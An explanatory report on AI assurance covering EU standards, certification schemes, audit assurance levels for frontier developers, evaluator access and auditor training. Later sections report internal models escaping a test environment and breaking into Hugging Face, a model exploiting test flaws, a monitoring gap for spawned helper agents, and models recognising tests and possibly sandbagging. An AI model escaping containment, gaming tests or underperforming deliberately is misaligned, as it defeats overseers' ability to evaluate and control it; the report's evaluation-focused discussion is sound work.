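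Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 is a standard for an organisation and doesn't specify how accurate or fair a system has to be. The standards meant to cover a system's own properties and the management of its risks were all still in development as of October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out to national standards bodies as a draft in May 2026. The lack of these standards matters most to providers of biometric systems, who can choose internal control only if they apply standards for the system requirements. EN 18286 isn't one of these, so they need a notified body until the others appear.

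The Commission can also write its own rules, called common specifications, where standards are missing or deficient. It said in its reply that it had no plans to do so, but that it was considering guidance to fill the gaps and would think again about common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, are responsible for the AI standards. In 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, where experts appointed by the national bodies draft the standards. Seven Commission officials observe its work and advise on the law but have no vote.

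Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated this work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an article about the group's findings, reports that 23 people in the sample of committee members (16%) came from academia and 13 (9%) from civil society. The remaining three-quarters or so came from industry and possibly other sectors.

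The Commission's reply to this charge relies on a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, it showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission also defended the companies' presence, arguing that translating legal requirements into technical ones takes industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the result.

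The two counts are hard to compare. The questionnaire groups four categories, and "independents" might include consultants whose clients nobody has to disclose. Outsiders can't check this, because the committee's membership list omits professional affiliations. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission called transparency a key principle of standard-setting and cited the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, the same code restricts them from revealing who else took part.

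The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly observes. The EU gives these four bodies a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, not just work on AI. Even so, the Commission concedes that the length of the process, its cost and a shortage of skills make it hard for them to contribute. A charity for people who stammer, for example, probably can't assign someone to a committee for years, as a large software company can.

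In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required their disclosure. The Commission reads the ruling as covering only standards already listed in the Official Journal. It says it must refuse access to preparatory papers because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Outsiders can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, and EU countries and the European Parliament can object formally once the Official Journal has listed a standard. Both opportunities come after the committee has made most of its choices.

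The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the reply of the European Commission (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) still announced a request for more openness. The finding of no maladministration concerns the Commission's conduct and doesn't establish who has the most influence on JTC 21.

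### Three voluntary designs

A vendor outside the EU, or one that wants an independent opinion before 2027, can choose from many voluntary schemes. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and reports that firms don't know which to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Three examples show how much these schemes can differ.

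IEEE, a professional association of engineers that publishes standards, runs *CertifAIEd*, which certifies AI products against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. An assessor trained and authorised by IEEE works out which criteria matter for the product and how much is at stake, then examines the developer's evidence. A certifier reviews the assessment and decides whether the product may carry IEEE's mark. The interview vendor would probably need to meet all four sets of criteria.

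Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments for governing AI, using published documents. They rated IEEE's CertifAIEd strong on measurement and assurance, but only partial on covering a system's life cycle and on giving buyers a usable signal. They rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on the life cycle but gave it no credit for the signal to buyers. The ratings are their own judgements of the schemes as documented, and don't show that products with the CertifAIEd mark work better.

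The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced *AIUC-1* in 2025 as a standard for AI agents. These systems use other software to carry out tasks, such as booking interviews and emailing candidates, with little supervision. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An accredited audit firm checks the controls of the company seeking certification, and testers attack the agent, for instance by trying to make it leak data or take actions it shouldn't. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the company must repeat the technical tests at least every quarter to keep it.

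The company behind the standard also arranges insurance for certified agents and uses the audit and test results to judge the risk. An insurer that certifies bad agents loses money when they fail, which gives it a reason to test honestly. But it loses money only when someone makes a claim, and a candidate who never learns that an agent treated her unfairly won't make one.

Singapore's media and technology regulator and the AI Verify Foundation, a body set up by the government, launched the *Global AI Assurance Pilot* in February 2025 to find out how to test applications built on generative AI. They paired 17 organisations that had deployed such applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot produced no certificates, but they published its lessons in May.

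The testers found that the risks worth testing depended on the context. A hospital's summarising tool and a bank's chatbot can use the same model but fail in different ways. Hardly any of the pairs had suitable test data, so they had to create it, often with help from people who knew the work. Sometimes testers had to examine intermediate steps as well as the final output, as someone testing the interview vendor's system would have to do with its speech recogniser. Many used a language model to grade the answers. This made large tests affordable, but the model needed careful instructions, and its grades had to be checked against human judgement.

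These findings make a general certificate for generative AI look difficult. If each pair needs its own risks, data and measurements, two systems may both pass after tests that have little in common. However, the organisers took volunteers, who are probably more willing than most organisations to share what a tester needs. The organisers opened a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025.

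| | IEEE CertifAIEd | AIUC-1 | Singapore pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Transparency, accountability, bias, privacy | Six areas of risk from AI agents | Chosen for each application |
| Tester | Assessor authorised by IEEE | Accredited auditor, plus technical testers | Specialist firm paired with the deployer |
| Result | Certificate and mark | Certificate, with access to insurance | Test findings and published lessons |
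| Renewal | Life-cycle coverage partial, according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues | Yearly, with tests at least every quarter | None, as the tests were one-off |

### A prototype that grades process and outcome

Each of these designs leaves much to the skill of the tester. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, a Carnegie Mellon University paper that first appeared in January 2026, tries to write down the whole procedure. It sets five requirements for an assurance framework: it should examine both how a system is built and its outcomes, cover every stage and everyone involved, give assessors clear instructions, produce concrete recommendations, and come with evidence that the framework works. Earlier research found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI offered no evidence of their usability or effectiveness.

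In the prototype, the assessor first identifies who filled each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and the people affected. A chart shows what each is responsible for at each stage, from the first business case to monitoring after launch. The assessor interviews them with set questions and collects data, code, models and documents.

A grid called a *maturity matrix* then turns this evidence into grades. It divides each stage into topics and gives each topic two grades, one for process and one for outcome, on a scale of lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. For the interview software, one topic is whether the system fits the way employers hire. A vendor that consulted recruiters thoroughly and got their approval would earn a high grade for process, but a low one for outcome if the software still disrupted their work. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent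 of the outcome grade.

The assessor finally gives the whole system one of four ratings. The lowest is for cases where access was too poor for an evaluation. The other three are for systems that fail baseline expectations, meet them without evidence of best practice, or meet best practice. A separate rating for poor access is a good idea because it stops a secretive company from passing just because evidence is missing. But the matrix gives all its topics equal weight, even though a serious bias in interview scores surely matters more to applicants than an awkward fit with office routines.

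The team tried the framework on two real systems. One labelled business documents at a large private firm, where the researchers interviewed four employees. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. At the firm, they found that managers had pushed for the tool because they wanted to show they were doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the tool's intended users. In the housing project, a user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. Examining only the models' outputs would have missed these problems.

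Six practitioners then commented on the framework after a ten-minute presentation. Most found it comprehensive and easy to learn. Three warned that differences in assessors' skill or judgement could cause mistakes. One thought the framework less suitable for general-purpose AI, and some wanted changes for companies that build on other firms' models.

This shows that the interviews can uncover problems, but not that the grades are right. The team collected no data, performance figures or documentation from either system, so it didn't really test the half of the framework that deals with outcomes. It interviewed nobody affected by the systems, such as people who needed housing. The firm had already retired its document tool, and the researchers had refined the framework on that same case. They did the assessments themselves, so nobody knows whether two independent assessors would give the same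 rating. PwC, an accounting firm with a commercial interest in assurance, sponsored the centre that helped fund the work. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and call for studies that follow systems over time and compare teams that use the framework with teams that don't.

### When the system changes

A certificate for a vendor's software can go out of date for reasons other than the vendor's own updates. The maker of the speech recogniser may change it without telling anyone. An employer may start to use the software for warehouse jobs, where candidates have different accents, so that the test no longer represents the people the software scores even though the code is the same. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so a certificate may be wrong about normal use from the day it is issued.

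One remedy is an expiry date. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for the high-risk uses the Act lists and five for AI in regulated products, and the body can extend it after a new assessment. Suppose each monthly update of a certified system has a 2% chance of pushing it over a limit, and nobody notices when this happens. The chance that the original result still holds is 0.98³, or 94%, after three months, 78% after a year and 38% after four years. The 2% is invented, but any constant monthly risk makes a four-year certificate less reliable by its end than a quarterly test.

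An expiry date is also a crude measure, since some systems hardly change in four years and others change in a week. The second remedy therefore ties a certificate's validity to changes in the system. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Extending the interview software to decisions about promotion would count, because it changes the purpose.

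If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider can describe in advance how the system and its performance will change. Changes within that description don't require a new assessment, so a vendor that retrains its model every month doesn't need a full assessment each time. How much this protects applicants depends on how narrowly the vendor defines the permitted changes. Somebody can check a condition such as "monthly retraining, with the stammering gap staying below 4 points on a fixed test", whereas "regular improvements to the model" would permit almost any change.

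Who decides whether a change is substantial depends on how the system was assessed. A provider with a notified body's certificate must tell the body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether a new assessment is necessary. Under internal control, the provider decides this about its own product, and it must spend time and money on any new assessment. An employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one, can also become responsible, because the Act then treats it as the provider.

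Retesting works only if the vendor knows that something has changed. The vendor can ask the maker of its speech recogniser for notice of updates, or pay to stay on a fixed version. Automation makes frequent testing easy, but a vendor that runs the same test every month will gradually tune its software to that test. The certifier can prevent this by keeping some of the test recordings secret and replacing them from time to time.

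*Continuous monitoring*, the third remedy, catches changes that nobody announced. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect data on performance after sale and to report serious incidents. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare this with aviation and medicines, which have long had accident and side-effect reporting, and note that the United States has no general equivalent for AI. They want certification to rest on continuing evidence from real use, with higher grades for systems that can prove a benefit. They think this is feasible because leading developers already keep test results, monitoring logs and incident records. That may be true of the largest AI companies, but a vendor with 25 staff might have much less of this evidence.

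The vendor of a hiring system can monitor the scores of people who stammer and notice if they fall, but it can't tell from more of this data whether the scores are fair. To judge fairness, it would need to know how well the candidates would have done the job, and employers learn this only about the people they hire. A periodic test with candidates whose ability the tester has measured another way, such as with a trial task, can provide some of the missing information.

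## Grading audits of frontier AI developers

Interview software is one product with one main use, but developers of *frontier AI* (general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the world's best) run many models at once and use some only internally. A thief could copy one of these models, or an unreleased model could do damage on the developer's own network. Outsiders see little of this and depend on what an auditor tells them.

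Two audits can reach the same conclusion and leave very different amounts of doubt. Suppose two auditors each report no sign that a developer's model can carry out serious cyberattacks. One spent three weeks questioning the model through an *API*, the interface that lets other software use it. The other spent six months repeating the developer's own tests and reading its records. To use invented numbers, if the model has the ability, the short audit has a 40% chance of finding it and the long one 90%, and neither raises false alarms. If a reader starts with a 20% suspicion that the model has the ability, the chance that it does and the short audit missed it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. After that audit's clean report, the reader's suspicion should fall to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.80), or 13%. After the long audit's, it should fall to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.80), or 2.4%.

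An *assurance level* is a grade for how much confidence an audit's conclusion supports. Accountants have long used two. For *limited assurance*, they mostly ask questions and compare figures, then state that nothing they saw suggests the accounts are wrong. For *reasonable assurance*, the grade of a full annual audit, they test records and controls in detail and state positively that the accounts are fair. Reasonable assurance is the higher grade, though it falls short of certainty. Sustainability reports often receive only limited assurance.

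Brundage and colleagues propose four grades for audits of frontier AI developers, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is. An auditor with full access could conclude, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are poor.

### Right about the part, wrong about the company

An auditor can describe a chatbot correctly and still mislead readers about the company behind it. The developer may run an unexamined internal version with wider permissions, or may relax a filter or add a tool after the tests. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, as when an agent chains many harmless-looking steps. Strong defenses on the public interface are also little evidence that the computers storing the model are secure.

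Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes *abstraction errors* and conclude that auditors should examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. Each higher level rules out more of these errors. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they stand to benefit from deeper audits, but their security example is hard to dismiss because at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

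### The four levels applied to one claim

Brundage and colleagues describe the levels in general terms. This example applies them to a claim a developer might make to customers: "our model weights are protected against theft". The *weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

**AAL-1, limited assurance.** The auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. The developer provides API access to several versions, lets the auditor switch off the filters that block harmful requests, and supplies some documents and written statements, which the auditor largely accepts without checking. To assess how the weights are protected, the auditor reads the security policy and can spot a glaring gap, such as a missing rule on who may copy them, but can't tell whether engineers follow the policy. *Embedded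 Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking such controls may require a trial attack on the live security systems, which nobody can do through an API alone. AAL-1 does not rule out deliberate concealment. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues nevertheless considered it the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. They acknowledged that some other fields would not call it an audit.

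**AAL-2, moderate assurance.** The work takes months, and the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The developer provides partial access to the models' inner workings, samples of its training and testing logs, and records of past incidents, and lets the auditor interview staff in several departments. The auditor repeats some internal tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. To assess protection against theft, the auditor could compare the policy with past incidents and ask security staff how often they make exceptions. An audit at this level should expose negligence, selectively reported favourable results, and basic security failures. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively lying, so the auditor could miss a second copy of the weights on an undisclosed server. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level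 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

**AAL-3, high assurance.** Auditors stay for years and may examine any system, decision or relevant internal message. They have full access to the models and monitor changes continuously. They also track the company's use of computing power to find undisclosed training. They would check every important security control themselves and could investigate an unexplained copy of the weights soon after it appeared. This rules out most concealment, but the audit still depends on the monitoring equipment working and at least one auditor being honest and competent. A customer who believes the developer would exploit any opening wouldn't rely on this level when the stakes are very high.

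**AAL-4, very high assurance.** The auditors assume that the company is trying to cheat and has ample resources to do so. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, use logs that reveal tampering, and take sample hardware apart to look for hidden changes. Informers can earn a reward for reporting theft or unaccounted computing power. This level is modeled on the verification of arms control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues think it may one day be necessary for an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. For the weights, the teams would look for hidden copies and attack the logs meant to reveal them. An entirely new method of evasion could still succeed.

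| Level | What the auditor still trusts | Deception ruled out | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Most of what the company states | None that is deliberate | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable |
| AAL-2 | That samples are representative and nobody is actively lying | Some selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
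| AAL-3 | The monitoring equipment and at least one auditor | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4 | Well-studied cryptography, and that no unknown trick exists | Nearly all, including small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

Brundage and colleagues are very uncertain about the costs. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible, although elsewhere in the paper they describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult and call only AAL-4 "infeasible". Independence requirements become stricter with each level, and at AAL-3 the auditee may no longer pay the auditor.

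### What each kind of access reveals

How much an auditor can discover about a model depends partly on how much access they have to it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides that access into three levels.

With *black-box* access, the auditor sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. This is enough to find many dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards. If the model refuses a request, however, the auditor may not know whether it could have done the task. Testing a version trained without refusals helps the auditor find out.

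*Grey-box* access adds limited information from inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question with a probability of 2%. An auditor who asks 20 times has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of never seeing that answer, but one who can see the probabilities will find it after asking once. The probabilities can also help an outsider work out the model's size and design, which is one reason developers hesitate to share them.

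With *white-box* access, the auditor can inspect all the model's internal calculations and retrain the model. Retraining could reveal an ability that ordinary questions don't. The auditor doesn't necessarily need a copy of the weights, because the developer can provide some of this access through a controlled interface.

An auditor with white-box access to a model still needs documents and interviews with staff to find out, for example, who can enter the building where the model's weights are stored. Records of decisions and incidents can reveal a test result that the company left out of its public report. Written procedures show only what should happen, but interviews can reveal that engineers skip a step when a release is late, if the engineers feel free to say so.

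Audits also depend on how much time evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access and time without defining them in detail. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine the degrees of model access with increasing amounts of information. ALs grade only what the auditor receives, whereas an AAL grades how far to trust the conclusion.

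In two engagements in 2026, evaluators worked inside developers' offices. In March, according to Charnock and colleagues in *Embedded Assessments*, an employee of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found several unknown weaknesses. One bug kept the system from monitoring helper agents that other agents had started, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. A tester who could only question a model would have had little chance of finding that bug.

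The other engagement followed an incident in which OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the work.

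Neither engagement fits a single AAL. The evaluators saw internal systems that an AAL-1 auditor would not, but they had no more time than AAL-1 allows and a narrower scope than AAL-2 requires. Readers given only one grade for such work would miss either its depth or its gaps, so they also need to know what the evaluators could see, for how long, and what they took on trust. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, the same access as employees who do similar work, and detailed public reports at least every quarter.

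### Whose rules the evaluators follow

An evaluator's freedom depends on terms agreed before the work starts. Four documents that might shape those terms come from groups with different interests.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, wrote the *AEF-1* standard in 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop it, has published an account of how it applies the standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, issued a report in August 2025 that describes its members' practices but does not prescribe standards. OpenAI, one of those developers, then published its own recommendations in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). NAAIMES, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance in July with *Automated Evaluation of Large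 Language Models* (2026).

| Document | Access | Publication | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Near-final model, and a request for one without safeguards | Evaluator controls its own report; developer may flag confidential material | No pay that depends on results; disclosure of funding and other conflicts |
| Frontier Model Forum | Minimum information necessary | No terms on the right to publish | Independence of judgement, without detailed rules |
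| OpenAI | Reasoning records where needed | Detailed list of what reports should contain, but no right to publish | No terms |
| NAAIMES | No terms for developers | Methods, settings and uncertainty | No terms |

The sharpest disagreement is about access. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), AEF-1 requires at least open-ended questioning of the model and ideally access to its internals, along with enough computing power and time. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary". That protects trade secrets but is a poor rule for an auditor following an unexpected lead, because nobody knows in advance what information the lead will require.

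SecureBio lets developers read a report before publication and point out confidential business information. Developers may not remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio states whether any deletion affects its conclusions. These are one organisation's practices and may go beyond what AEF-1 requires, but they are much stricter than OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation.

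The Frontier Model Forum lists independent judgement as one feature of a good assessment, but says a company's own staff can carry out some open-ended assessments if they are separate enough from the teams they check. EU regulators were still working on their requirements in June 2026, when the EU AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to advise on the independence required of external evaluators.

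OpenAI is more useful on the quality of the tests. It asks evaluators to report the exact system, the tools it could use, the budget and any signs of cheating. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the model at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test. Evaluators can also underestimate a model. In a cyberattack test by the UK AI Security Institute, performance improved by up to 59% when the evaluators raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million *tokens*, the small units of text a model processes, and it was still rising at the limit. Failure on a test with a small token budget is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

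NAAIMES has a narrower scope, covering only automatically graded tests of models. It advises evaluators to keep the questions they use to tune a test separate from those they use for the final score. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and tests of how a model tends to behave, so it leaves out much of what an auditor of a frontier developer would need.

Evaluators may have good rules and still lack the means to apply them. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each of the network's three published joint testing exercises also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model, though it may have been able to. An institute that can't repeat a test has to trust whoever ran it, much as an AAL-1 auditor trusts the developer.

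### When the model recognises the test

The four levels deal mainly with deception by the company. If a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, the results can mislead both the auditor and the company, even when both are honest.

OpenAI describes an evaluation in which Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly, when it understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove its abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 did not sandbag, scoring 100% on two versions of one test and 99.6% on another. But when Apollo read the model's reasoning, it found at least moderate signs in 52% of the samples that the model suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Apollo found such signs in 0% of comparison samples.

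The high scores are still evidence against sandbagging, but weaker than they first appear. The model may have answered honestly because it always does, or because it recognised the test. The gap between 52% and 0% suggests that something in the scenario itself revealed that it was a test, which a more realistic scenario might avoid.

Discarding the suspicious samples would only partly help. If a model passes all of 1,000 tests, a standard rule of thumb lets the auditor be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions is below 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Discarding 520 samples because the model suspected a test raises the limit to 3/480, or about 0.6%, which is still low. But the model may also have recognised some of the remaining 480 samples as tests without writing this down. NAAIMES warns that the absence of such remarks doesn't show that a model is unaware, and that measuring silent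 awareness is still an open research problem. It recommends that evaluators report any awareness they observe and discuss how it affects the result.

Deeper access gives auditors more kinds of evidence. At AAL-2, they can examine a model's internals for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. Evaluators inside a company can also study records of what its agents did during ordinary work rather than in tests.

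The problem can even affect the claim about stolen weights. An auditor can test defences against human thieves by hiring skilled attackers to try to break in. But testing whether a model could copy its own weights to an outside computer may require letting it try, and a model that recognises the test could fail on purpose.

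## Training and qualifying AI auditors

The title "AI auditor" covers two jobs, and few people have the training for both. Auditors need to understand how language models behave to tell whether a model has recognised a test, and how companies keep records to find out whether a manager approved a release.

### What an auditor has to be able to do

An auditor assessing a vendor of interview software against ISO/IEC 42001 has to notice that the risk assessment never considers people who stammer. This takes knowledge of the standard, some idea of how speech recognition fails, and the confidence to press a senior manager about the omission. A product certifier testing the software itself has to choose matched recordings, calculate a confidence interval and realise that using clean transcripts would hide the recogniser's mistakes.

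ISO/IEC 42006 makes the certification body responsible for finding qualified auditors. Its clause on resources separates generic from specific technical competence and covers how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience, how the certification body uses outside technical experts, and what personnel records it keeps. These requirements apply to the certification body, so an individual can't be "certified to ISO/IEC 42006", even if a course advertisement implies otherwise.

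ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires the people who review applications and decide on certificates to be competent. It suggests ways to evaluate them, including reading their records, interviewing them, giving them an exam and watching them work.

One person doesn't need every skill. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a technical expert can advise the audit team but can't act as an auditor, and must be accompanied by one. A speech scientist could therefore spend a day with the interview vendor's engineers and explain to the auditors what the test results mean. This makes good use of scarce specialists, but whoever plans the audit must know enough about speech recognition to see that the audit needs a speech scientist, and the auditors must know enough to ask useful questions.

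The UK government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to find out which skills AI auditors need. They found that every auditor needs to know about risks and how to reduce them, legal and ethical requirements, and the client's sector. Auditors also have to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. The other skills they need depend on which of two kinds of work they do. *Governance audit* examines how an organisation makes decisions about AI, and depends more on soft skills such as leadership and strategy. *Technical assessment* examines the system and requires deeper knowledge of how complex AI works.

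This division partly explains why advice to would-be auditors conflicts. Audit Workshop's *How to Become an ISO 42001 AI Management System Auditor* (2026), a guide from a company that sells auditor courses, says that auditors needn't be data scientists or software engineers because the role is about governance. SFIA, a framework for describing digital skills, lists a deeper ability to question technical systems as part of what distinguishes auditors from governance staff. Both descriptions can be right for different jobs. But a governance auditor without technical training can do harm by accepting a test report that a technical assessor would have rejected.

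### When the auditor has to invent the test

The people Fathom interviewed for *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (2026) described work that would be hard to teach from a textbook. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation company Humane Intelligence PBC, gave the example of a client who worried that an AI navigation system might distract drivers. No existing benchmark measured this, so her team had to decide what counts as distraction and build a test for it. She said she has to define a good result with the client in every engagement because the field has no clear standards.

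Chowdhury also stressed the need to understand the people who will use a product. The same system needs a different evaluation if the company sells it to children, to people in another country or to people with disabilities. The interview vendor might hire an excellent statistician who tests for differences between men and women but never thinks of people who stammer. A recruiter or a speech therapist might think of them at once but be unable to design the test.

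AI agents are harder still to evaluate. Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that repeatable tests are very difficult because an agent can meet so many situations. If the developer hasn't built a way to run such tests, an outside auditor can attack the agent to look for weaknesses or test its components one at a time, and must then judge whether the whole agent is probably safe. This judgement matters because, as Brundage and colleagues warned, components that are safe separately can be dangerous together. An examiner would struggle to mark an auditor's judgement, because experts may disagree about the right answer.

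Fathom concludes that the expertise needed to audit AI is split between professional auditors, who understand evidence, independence and the responsibility of signing an opinion, and AI researchers and engineers, who understand how the systems fail. Brown has written that each group needs to engage seriously with the other's work and that neither has fully done so.

### Learning on the job

The UK government and the Turing Institute found that assurance firms rely on in-house training because outside courses are expensive and offer auditors little of practical use. Existing courses in cybersecurity, data science, internal audit and software engineering cover some of the skills. Britain's occupational standards, which describe what particular jobs require, include the important skills, but they don't mention AI audit or set out which combination an auditor needs. Newcomers have no clear and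 accessible route into the work.

In-house training lets a trainee watch an experienced auditor question a reluctant engineer, then try it under supervision. It also lets the firm teach the methods it uses. But outsiders can't judge the result. A firm with poor methods will pass them on, and its trainees may not learn of the faults until they move elsewhere. Small firms, which told the government that they struggle to attract and keep skilled staff, may have nobody senior enough to teach.

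Poor tools make the problem worse. The government cites research by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit, suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could result in harm. Someone who has learned only to run a tool and copy its score into a report can't tell when the tool has this flaw. An auditor should be able to explain what the score measures and when it would mislead.

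Clients can see little of this. Brown told Fathom that an impressive LinkedIn profile doesn't show whether a person has ever done an audit. Large companies tend to call one of a few well-known providers, which favours established ones whether or not they are the best. Chowdhury thinks recognising individual experts requires "something to assess them against".

### Four routes to a qualification

A newcomer can collect four kinds of evidence of competence, and a CV often presents them all as "certified".

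| Route | Who vouches for the auditor | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course certificate | The training provider | The person completed the course and passed any test it included | Whether the person can carry out an audit |
| Personal certification | A body that certifies people, ideally one that meets ISO/IEC 17024 | The person met a published set of competence requirements and has kept the certification up to date | How well the person works on problems the assessment didn't cover |
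| Professional registration | A professional body | The person's knowledge and experience met the profession's standard, and the person accepted its rules of conduct | Whether the body investigates complaints and removes bad auditors |
| Supervised experience | An employer or senior auditor | Someone watched the person do real audits | Whether the supervisor was a good judge |

ISO/IEC 17024 is the general standard for bodies that certify people, in any trade from welding to accounting. It requires a certifier to base its scheme on an analysis of the job, assess candidates fairly and consistently, and have rules for renewing, suspending and withdrawing certification. Unlike most course certificates, certification under the standard has to be renewed. This matters in AI auditing, where a technique learned three years ago may be obsolete.

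The UK government distinguishes certification, which develops people's expertise in a particular subject, from registration, in which an authority assesses their existing skills and experience. Its model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which describes the competence and commitment expected of professionals in general and then recognises specialisms. An AI version could register governance auditors and technical assessors separately, so clients would know which they were hiring.

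Supervised experience is the only route that depends on observing real work. Even Audit Workshop, which sells courses, recommends that people from quality and compliance jobs ideally get some before auditing independently. Supervised experience is hard to scale because each trainee takes up an experienced auditor's time, and the field has few experienced auditors.

### Five credentials

Courses for ISO/IEC 42001 *lead auditors*, who run audit teams, are the most direct preparation for conducting certification audits like those the interview vendor went through. In July 2026, Audit Workshop advertised an online, self-paced course for lead auditors at $299, reduced from $789. Its shorter courses on the standard and on internal audits cost $139 and $219. Exemplar Global, which certifies auditors, recognises the company as a training provider.

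Audit Workshop considers people who already audit quality or information security best placed to become AI auditors, because they know how to gather evidence and write up a nonconformity and mainly need to learn about AI. Software developers need to learn auditing instead. A single course for both groups will probably cover things that half the class already knows. It also can't give an experienced quality auditor an engineer's understanding of machine learning in a few days of video.

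ISACA, an association for IT auditors and managers, launched *Advanced in AI Audit* (AAIA) in 2025 for auditors who already hold a recognised qualification, such as its own Certified Information Systems Auditor. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, offers *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* (AIGP), which anyone can attempt. The UK government lists IAPP's programme among those that may teach some of the skills an auditor needs. BABL AI trains auditors and carries out audits. ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes criteria for auditing AI systems and trains people to apply them.

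| Credential | Main audience | Main subject | The issuer's other interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor course | People who will audit AI management systems | The standard and how to audit against it | Providers sell the training |
| ISACA's AAIA | Experienced auditors with an existing qualification | AI governance, AI operations and audit techniques | ISACA sells study materials for its exam |
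| IAPP's AIGP | People who manage AI governance | Laws, risks and responsible development and use of AI | IAPP sells training for its exam |
| BABL AI's auditor certificate | People who want to audit algorithms and AI systems | Risk assessment, testing and audit | BABL AI sells audits |
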